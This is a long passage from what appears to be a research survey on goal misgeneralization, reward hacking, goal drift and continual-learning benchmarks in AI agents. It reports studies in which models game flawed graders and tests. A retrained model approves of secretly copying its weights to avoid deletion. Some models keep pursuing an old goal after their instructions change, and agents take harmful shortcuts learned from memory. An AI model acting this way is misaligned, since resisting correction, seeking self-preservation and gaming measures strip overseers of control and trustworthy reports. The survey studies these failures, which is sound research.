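*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

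An agent can score fairly well on the intended goal without pursuing it, so the score can hide the failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent that took no account of the coin still got it in 55.50% by running into it. The standard agent's small advantage could come from being better at staying alive.

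It is harder to say what the agents were pursuing instead of the coin. Langosco and colleagues let some of them run through the end wall, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. The part of the agent that chose its moves therefore favoured going right, but its *critic*, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall. Because the two parts favoured different outcomes, and neither favoured the coin, even a very simple agent may not have a single objective.

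In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Agents trained with few keys kept collecting them when there were twice as many keys as chests. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

These results show that training with a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, which is an important premise of the argument about learned objectives. They don't show that the agents perform search, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They also don't show agents getting better at a rival goal, because the agents had no memory and their weights stayed fixed during the test. Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, but the experimenters knew which feature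 to vary, and the designers of a real system may not know this.

### Agents that go on learning

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds to the definition the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, or at least learn to do so quickly. Without that condition, an agent that can't do the task might look as if it had the wrong goal. Two of the paper's agents learned from new experience during the test.

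One agent earned rewards for chopping trees in a grid world. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left standing. The agent's weights kept changing, and nobody reset the world. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement brought more reward. Then it became good enough to destroy almost every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained, and both the trees and the reward recovered. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent wiped them out permanently.

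Shah and colleagues count the middle period as goal misgeneralization, since the agent behaved as if it wanted to chop as fast as possible. The overcutting could also have been a mistake by an agent that had never seen scarcity and didn't know what overcutting would do. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by first teaching a copy of the agent how trees grow back, without rewarding it, and then checking whether it still overcut. In either case, continued training corrected the behaviour only after the damage was done, which was too late wherever the damage was permanent.

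The other agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following this partner and accumulating negative reward, even though its inputs included its past reward. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

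The partner had always been right in training, so the agent had no need to check its reward, as with the red doors. The agent may have had a fixed aim of following its partner, or it may have mistakenly treated the partner as the best evidence about the order. Removing the misleading partner halfway through an episode would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent then used its negative rewards to look for a better order, the second would become more likely.

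Shah and colleagues found this failure in an existing agent, but they had designed many of their other examples to fail. They point out that such examples provide little evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, also deliberately produced a failure, this time in a language model whose weights keep changing. They first trained a small model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses the same questions when they are labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The trained model imitated each one about half the time. They then trained it with rewards on questions labelled A only. Its accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

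A simplified model explains why. Suppose the system follows policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$, where $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. Gradient ascent on the average training reward changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

Here $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on the training questions, and $\bar R$ is the average over the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. The equation doesn't include how a policy behaves on other questions, so training can favour one that behaves terribly on them.

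The score fell because training selected between behaviours that the experimenters had already put in the model, so the model did not gain a new objective. It did not lose ability either, since it could still answer the same questions under label A. In a further experiment, the experimenters labelled tasks by year. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on those but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. Continued training could in principle always lag one step behind. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as proof that such failures are possible and don't expect naturally occurring failures to look much like the ones in their models.

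### A score that rises while quality stalls

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring both curves in a system with frozen weights. One copy of a language model revised a college application essay, and another copy graded it and gave advice. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays. The intended goal was a better essay according to human readers, and the rival goal was a higher grade from the model. Three people graded each version using the same instructions as the model, without seeing the other versions.

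With GPT-3.5, the model's grades rose well above the human grades, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Human readers agreed with the model only that grammar and punctuation kept improving. With GPT-4, the model's grades were still inflated, but the human grades also rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues call this divergence *in-context reward hacking*, meaning that a model raises its score on a flawed measure of success within its context, without any change to its weights.

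Their explanation is that the writer and grader have the same weaknesses and drift together towards essays that both overrate. But a third copy of GPT-3.5, used as a control, graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds and gave grades close to the human ones. If the revisions had added features that GPT-3.5 generally overrates, this copy should have overrated the essays too. The inflated grades therefore seem to depend on the grader's conversation history. The gap between the grader's grades and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the writer and grader saw different amounts of the history. Error in the grader looks more likely than the writer having adopted high grades as an objective. An experimenter could test this by having a grader that has not seen the earlier rounds guide each revision, and checking whether the gap returns.

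Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work by another team, led by a different researcher named Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement. With simulated people as the judges, both engagement and toxicity rose. The toxicity was a side effect of the model getting better at the fixed objective in its prompt, which left out something people care about. This did not require the model to have a competing objective of its own.

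*COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases for programs they were writing and found considerable in-context reward hacking, even in the latest models of the time. The models could change only their own code, not the tests. Their behavior could be a mistake as easily as a preference for passing tests, since a programmer who trusted a faulty test would do the same. Telling a model that some tests might be wrong, and asking it which ones, would show whether it knew they were faulty.

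### Goal drift over long runs

An agent can also move away from its instructions without any score to chase. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit, and over many trading quarters the agent received news and emails favouring the competing goal of lower carbon emissions. In other runs, the roles of the two goals were reversed. The drift score is

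$$GD=\phi_b-\phi_e$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks suited to its assigned goal, and $\phi_b$ is the share when nobody applies pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. If the share rises, the score is zero.

When the instructions merely stated the profit goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the assigned goal was emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. An explicit order to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of loose instructions, since an employee told to maximise profits might still consider a report of poisoned groundwater. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that the field still has no criterion for separating acceptable adaptation from goal drift.

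In a harder test, Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the profit phase. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, although it was slightly slow to sell old holdings in the hardest conditions. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the context was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

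GPT-4o mini may have continued the pattern simply by mistake, but at the end of most runs that combined the switch with pressure, it also named a goal that conflicted with its instructions. Its working objective may have changed, or it may have read its own record and described it accurately. Pointing out the original instruction at that stage and letting it trade for longer would help show which explanation is right.

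*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with models released in 2025. Under pressure alone, every newer model kept to its assigned goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the stock-trading experiments.

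Several others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as a form of drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. Going by the table at the start of this section, it looks more like poor execution of an unchanged objective. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well after taking over.

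Keeping to a goal isn't always desirable, because an agent that resists every pressure on its goals could also resist a legitimate correction. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt partway through, changing the goal from maximising profit to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

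Some long runs go wrong without any competing goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes gets stuck in a loop of confused behaviour, from which it rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly connected to the context filling up. They are plain errors, since the agent makes no progress towards any evident goal. The survey also warns that software that compresses a long context to save space can silently delete constraints the agent was supposed to follow. The agent could then appear to have abandoned a rule when it had only lost the text.

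### Memory, tools and self-training

Agents that keep what they learn can carry a problem from one session to the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improved by retraining their model, storing experience, writing tools or reorganising the steps of their work. They call unintended, harmful changes from this process *misevolution*. The table shows how two coding agents responded to requests for harmful code. The last column shows the results with a short added prompt, which told the first agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the second to pay attention to safety.

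| What the agent changed | Response | Before | After | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attack | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attack | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The first agent's memory held strategies it had learned from ordinary software repairs. The second agent's new workflow generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed, which was often the most dangerous when the request was harmful. Both results can be explained without a new objective, because the agents changed to get better at coding and refusing harmful requests didn't help with that. The main results also include only one of the two curves needed to compare coding ability with safety.

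Models that invented their own coding problems and retrained on the solutions also became gradually less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This resembles the forgetting of earlier skills. The problems with tools looked more like carelessness. On average, the agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases.

The closest case to a changed objective was a simulated customer-service agent. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking during deployment, but the agent may have aimed to satisfy customers all along and drawn a bad conclusion from one experience. If it stopped giving refunds once they brought low ratings, that would suggest it was pursuing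 ratings rather than refunds themselves. If it kept pursuing ratings after being told they no longer counted, that would be stronger evidence that its objective had changed. The collapse was also measured on only ten test requests.

In a separate test, Shao and colleagues handwrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models given these memories often took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business, but they never took it without the memories. The reminder that memories were only references cut the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%, so part of the problem was that the models trusted the memories too much. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *MemEvoBench* that safety fell substantially when agents stored biased feedback, and that fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent the decline.

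Failures can rise over time for reasons other than memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email assistant 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, dating from when the company was nearing collapse. Violations increased over time, but they also increased for an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved the memory at several stages and tested each saved copy on the same requests, without letting it store anything new. They counted a violation only if the model behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content came from the stored material.

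Measured this way, violations still tended to rise as memory grew, in eight kinds of memory system. Shuffling the order of the experiences made little difference, which suggests that the amount and content of the material mattered most. In one example, a summary recorded that severance payments ranged from £15,000 to £25,000. When another employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. This was simply an error, since the assistant was trying to answer the question but used information that didn't apply. The method would still suit a study of objectives well, because an experimenter would only have to score each saved copy on a rival goal too.

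Training on feedback can also change how a model tends to behave. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes four open-weight models that were trained on the conversations of their own that simulated users liked most. Models trained with biased users became more dishonest under pressure than models trained with normal users. The rival goal came from the training objective, because the selection rewarded pleasing biased users. A similar concern arose with a deployed system in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT.

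### New facts and old values

Learning something about the world can also change an agent's behaviour. Juggins (2026, *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*) trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 artificial documents about an invented research consortium. According to the documents, the consortium had concluded in 2027 that some advanced AI systems were moral persons. The model came to treat this as true in most tests of belief.

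Juggins then asked 50 questions about an AI caught stealing from its user. The original model almost never sided with the AI, but the retrained model did in 38% of its answers. Putting the same information in the prompt had an even larger effect. In longer conversations about AI welfare, the retrained model called itself a moral person. In one conversation it approved of secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion, but it also described disabling a shutdown mechanism as illegitimate. In five workplace scenarios that involved shutdown, blackmail or conflicts between people and AIs, it behaved much like the original model. The results of a sixth scenario were hard to interpret because the retrained model had begun to invent tool calls.

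Juggins does not conclude that the model's goals changed, because the experiment measured only behaviour. A model that had always cared about moral persons would also act differently once it counted itself as one. Likewise, the imaginary cleaning robot's criterion stayed the same while its beliefs about the world became more accurate. A useful next test would be to convince the model that the consortium's findings were false. If it went back to its old answers, that would show that a belief had changed. If it kept defending its survival for other reasons, more than that belief would have changed.

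*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a slower process that a single fact wouldn't reveal. An agent that reflects on its aims might come to see its many values as special cases of a few simpler ones, then apply the simpler ones where the original values would have led to a different choice. Testing for this would require letting an agent revise its own principles over a long period, saving copies at each stage, and giving each copy the same moral conflicts. For agents whose weights change during use, the post suggests a small amount of daily training on the intended character before they return to work.

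## Tests of whether current AI systems improve with practice

Researchers have to establish that a system improves with practice before they can ask what it improves at. A high score on a series of problems doesn't show improvement, because a strong model can solve them all with abilities it had before the first one.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 job-like tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. The best of 17 setups, the coding agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments. This headline completion rate does not separate what the agent learned along the way from what it could already do. Feedback and one more try after a failure raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but some of that gain could come simply from having a second try.

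### Measuring gain

Gain, as defined at the start, isolates learning by subtracting what the same system scores without its earlier experience. To average results from domains with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide this difference by the *headroom*, the most that the system could have gained:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{reward with experience}-\text{reward without it}}{\text{maximum reward}-\text{reward without it}}$$

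Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25% of its headroom. An agent that scores 0.80 both times is better at the task than the first agent but has learned nothing useful. An agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.95 also gains 0.15, but that is 75% of its headroom.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) requires more than a positive gain for continual learning. The improvement should also survive delay and interference, the system should be able to revise it when the world changes, and it should carry over to new problems. The paper also warns that a longer context or extra computation can produce an improvement that looks like an effect of memory.

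### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, published in June 2026, has 301 problems in six domains: fixing bugs in two software projects, mapping radio transmitters, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure that a model could not have learned in training. In poker, for example, the agent plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits. The first opponent calls every bet, so bluffing is useless and large bets on good cards pay well. After 20 hands a more aggressive opponent takes over, and the first one returns at hand 51. The database changes halfway through, as described earlier.

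The table shows some of the June results, averaged over the six domains. "Full context" means the model's input includes the whole history. With a notepad, the model writes notes for itself. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook of lessons.

| Way of keeping experience | Model | Gain (with 95% interval) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
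| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the simplest method, full context, beats dedicated memory systems. It had the highest gain with Sonnet 4.6 but only tied with Mem0 with GPT-5.4. Their live leaderboard had somewhat different figures on 25 November 2026. Full context and Claude Code tied at 24.1% with Sonnet 4.6, while Mem0 was ahead of full context with GPT-5.4, at 22.4% against 18.9%. The leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems, none with a model newer than April 2026. The series are also short, at most 120 problems, which favours keeping everything in context.

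The averages hide large differences between domains. Claude Code gained 65.1% of its headroom in sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database, where its average score per question rose from 0.21 to 0.55. No system worked out the hidden structure in the survival estimates. The Sonnet agent with a notepad had the largest gain on that task because its score without experience was so low, and its final score was still the worst. In poker, the same agent won about 317 big blinds (the game's standard stake) when it played each hand with no memory of earlier ones, but only 115 when it had its notes.

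Agents often held on to an early wrong belief even after feedback that the answers based on it were wrong. They also sometimes overreacted to new data. One sales agent had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast almost flat sales for the next five years. That forecast turned out too low, and a year later the agent forecast growth of about 16% a year. An ideal Bayesian learner would have changed its forecast only as much as one more year of data justified.

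One way to deal with outdated beliefs is to check them before storing them. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), the program that writes an agent's memory can also query the live database. On the database task with changing rules, this raised the total score to 22.6, from 20.0 with a memory built only from records of past attempts. It also reduced the number of queries the agent needed per question from 5.6 to 4.7.

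### Mixed problems and newer models

Asawa and colleagues tested each domain separately, so everything in an agent's history came from the same kind of work. In October, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Routed Continual Learning* by mixing the six domains together. They also added 97 customer-service conversations at a bank and included newer models. The table shows average reward, with a maximum of 1. These rewards aren't comparable with the gains above, but the differences between columns show what experience added.

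| Model | No history | One shared history | Sorted histories | Sorted, with a choice of memory types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |

A single shared history helped little, and Opus 5 did slightly worse with it than with no history. Sorting the history into groups made a large difference. Before each problem, a language model read the problem and short descriptions of the groups, then picked a group or started a new one, without being told which domain the problem came from. Sorting also made the runs much cheaper, because the agent no longer had to read thousands of irrelevant lines.

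For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores in the last column are nearly as high as those with a perfect assignment of problems to groups (0.408 and 0.478). The last column's scores are partly due to human choices, though. Philip and colleagues selected the five memory types while developing their system on the same six domains, and three of the types are statistical tools for numerical data, which suit jobs like sales forecasting.

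How much an agent can gain also depends on whether earlier problems contain anything useful for later ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series of coding, research and language tasks in which later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary series not arranged for reuse. How well agents learned new things differed clearly between memory designs on the constructed series, but mostly not on the ordinary ones. On ordinary series and on separate test tasks, gains were often small and memory sometimes made agents worse. A small gain may therefore mean that the agent learns badly or that there was little to learn. Someone choosing a memory system needs the constructed series to distinguish between designs, though an agent in daily use will probably meet a mixture of tasks closer to the ordinary series.

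Other tests from the second half of 2026 are more favourable to memory. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of work under two harnesses. For every model, every memory setup beat the same harness without memory. Adding a separate memory system to a harness that already kept its own notes was less reliable, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. Even with no memory system installed, one model recovered rules from earlier sessions by calling a tool that the other models rarely used. If information from earlier sessions leaks into the run "without experience" like this, the measured gain will be too small.

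*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gave agents 100 connected tasks in each of five domains, in order of increasing difficulty. Agents that kept their experience from earlier tasks generally did better than agents reset before each task, but the improvement varied a lot between models and domains.

### Faster starts with similar results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents get better at machine-learning research. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use from different sources, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, while another started each problem without them.

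The researchers scored both the final solution and how early the agent found good ones. For the second measure, they tracked the score of the best solution so far and averaged it over the half hour. Suppose two agents both end with a solution worth 0.80, but one finds it after 5 minutes and the other after 20. If both score 0 until then, their averages are 0.67 and 0.27. The first agent scores 0.40 higher on this measure, although the final solutions are equally good.

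| Agent's model | Gain in the time-averaged score | Gain in the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. Agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from producing a first working solution earlier, or a better first one. When Qin, Deng and colleagues measured both time and score from the first working solution, the agents with experience improved less than those without it.

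That last result is partly because a good first solution leaves little room for improvement. The strongest models may also have had little room to improve, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 80 out of 100 without experience, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 70. Most of the comparisons also use only one pair of runs, so a one-point difference in the final score means little. The evidence for the head start is much stronger, because it appeared in all five agents.

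To find out what carried over, Qin, Deng and colleagues gave agents in fresh sessions only the summary cards they had written about earlier experiments. In some runs, the cards came from an unrelated series. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution but lowered their time-averaged scores. Sonnet 4.6 had a worse first solution but a higher time-averaged score. Final scores changed little, though GPT-5.6 Sol's got worse. In one case, very specific cards kept Sonnet working on a weaker type of forecasting model.

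### An outer loop that learned nothing transferable

Agents in these tests use experience in whatever way their training enabled. Researchers could also try to improve how a frozen model learns by running a new outer loop over its prompt. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried this and reported a negative result in September in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*.

Each task was to predict one person's choices. A frozen model with 30 billion weights read some of the person's past choices, wrote a short profile, and used it to predict how the person would categorise a news article or rate a product. The outer loop rewrote the instruction for writing profiles. It showed the model where profiles of 40 training users had led to mistakes, prompted it for a better instruction, and kept the version that worked best on 30 other users. The final test used 200 new users for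 each kind of prediction.

| What the model had | Correct news categories | Average error in ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| A profile of some other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| A profile, with the original instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| A profile, with the evolved instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| A profile, with an instruction evolved on mismatched users | 74.0% | 0.425 |
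| 20 of the user's own past items | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The inner loop worked, since information about a user improved the predictions. The outer loop added no measurable improvement. The instruction it produced did no better than the starting instruction, and not significantly better than one evolved in a control that deliberately used the wrong people's profiles. For ratings, showing the model the user's past items worked far better than any profile, probably because a short summary loses the details of how generously someone rates.

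Byrne and colleagues attribute the failure to the score that the outer loop used to choose instructions. The score barely changed when they swapped the users' histories, so selecting on it couldn't favour instructions that adapt well to the right person. In the news task, the swap lowered the score by 3.3 percentage points, but the interval, from a gain of 5.0 to a loss of 11.7, is too wide to show that the score contains no useful signal. In the final test, profiles of the right user did better than profiles of someone else, so the match evidently matters, and thirty users may have been too few to detect its effect. News accuracy was about nine points higher on those thirty than on new users, so the outer loop did overfit to them. The result is a good reason to use such controls when testing any claim about learned prompts, but it provides little evidence about what an outer loop could achieve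 with thousands of users.

### A board game, played again and again

On 1 July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, which tested whether models improve at *Earthborne Rangers* by playing it repeatedly. *Earthborne Rangers* is a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Its opening segment has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. The models could play 10 or 30 times, take notes, and treat the first 80% of the playthroughs as practice.

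Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve in up to 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below the 20 objectives that an expert reached. Their first attempts were probably better than those of many beginners, so they could play to some extent.

Much of the models' trouble came from a rule about fatigue. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds a day, and practice didn't change this. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped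 more.

At the end of July, Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI had hired, reviewed the benchmark. It praised the game as a test but thought the setup could hide learning. Between playthroughs, a model could retain information only through its notes and through *compaction*, in which software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the page that documents the benchmark, the audit led to these suggestions and replies:

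| Auditors' suggestion | Epoch AI's reply |
|---|---|
| Test with notes or compaction switched off | Impractical, but a comparison with much shorter runs comes close |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of the ability being tested |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Declined after trying 18, which cost much more and had little effect |
| Warn agents before compaction | Declined, because coping with it is also part of the test |
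| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined, because users will normally have each company's own method |

These replies are reasonable if the aim is to measure how models perform as their makers supply them. They also mean that a flat score is weak evidence that a model *can't* learn the game, and Epoch AI agrees that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can do.

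The comparison with shorter runs works much like gain. In one condition, an agent plays ten times and is scored on the better of its last two playthroughs. In the other, it plays only twice and knows that both count. Taking the better of two in both conditions keeps the longer run from scoring higher just because it had more chances at a lucky game. At the time of the audit, the differences were around zero or negative. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models achieved between 2 and 3 more.

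Better models are probably the main reason for the change, since Epoch AI also saw the models' notes improve. Epoch AI also changed the setup. From late August, it told agents more clearly that they had to discover the objectives themselves, and in September it added an alternative harness in which several agents can play at once.

Epoch AI also recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out early. They also played up to ten times, using a similar text interface, and the best player reached all 21 objectives. For people, Epoch AI had to compare the last two playthroughs with the first two, because each person could play the game for the first time only once. This comparison may exaggerate human learning if people experiment more when the score doesn't count, although Epoch AI saw no one play the early games carelessly.

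GPT-6 Astra then scored far higher than earlier models by exploiting a single card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue management and slow travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI removed the card in September because it wanted to measure the broader ability to learn the game instead of whether a model finds one trick. Older models had used the card but gained little from it, and several scored about the same when Epoch AI retested them without it.

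Finding a powerful card is a legitimate way to win, and if Astra found it through practice, it was learning. But it was getting better at collecting objectives, which the score rewarded, and not at the range of skills Epoch AI designed the score to measure. Even with the ban, the best models now average higher scores than the median person and occasionally match the top human players, though most of the rise could have come from better play at the outset rather than from improvement with practice.

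### What survives between requests

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a shorter span. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, made by ARC Prize, which also runs the coloured-grid puzzles discussed earlier. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who were also new to the game. This comes closer to measuring learning than a success rate does, because every extra action is extra experience the player needed.

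ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts the conversation when it gets long. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
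|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The weights and the games were the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what the model could keep. Under the standard harness, anything it didn't write down was lost at the next request, including half-finished plans and ideas it had ruled out. It then had to work them out again, which would explain why more effort helped so much there and hardly at all when the reasoning was preserved. On games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with its reasoning preserved. The second harness also adds compaction, so the comparison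 doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

A poor result on a test of practice can therefore come from how information is stored rather than from the model's ability to learn. This may partly explain the July results for *Earthborne Rangers*, since those agents also depended on notes and summaries. Changing only the compaction setting moved some models' scores there by one to three objectives. The notes and the preserved reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 are context that the harness saves, and unlike test-time training, they do not change the model's weights. The scores cover learning within a game, not whether playing nine games makes a model quicker at the tenth.

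Outsiders can also check a model's notes more fully than its preserved reasoning. ARC Prize could read Astra's notes, which used an algebraic shorthand the model had invented for objects, rules and planned moves, but not the preserved reasoning that came with the near-perfect scores.

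## Observation of deployed systems that learn from use

Companies ran systems that learn from use long before they had language models, mostly to choose which advertisements, videos or products to show people. Such a system predicts whether a person will click on something, and what the person does becomes a new training example.

In a simple version, the model combines a list of features $x$ (the advertisement, the time of day, the person's past clicks) into a click probability $p$. The outcome $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 for none, and online gradient descent then changes the weights:

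$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,(y-p)\,x$$

Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance that a viewer will click an advertisement. A click pushes the prediction up with a strength of 0.98, and each view without a click pushes it down with a strength of 0.02. One click therefore balances 49 views without one, so the prediction stays at 2% only if people click once in 50 views, and it falls if they click less often.

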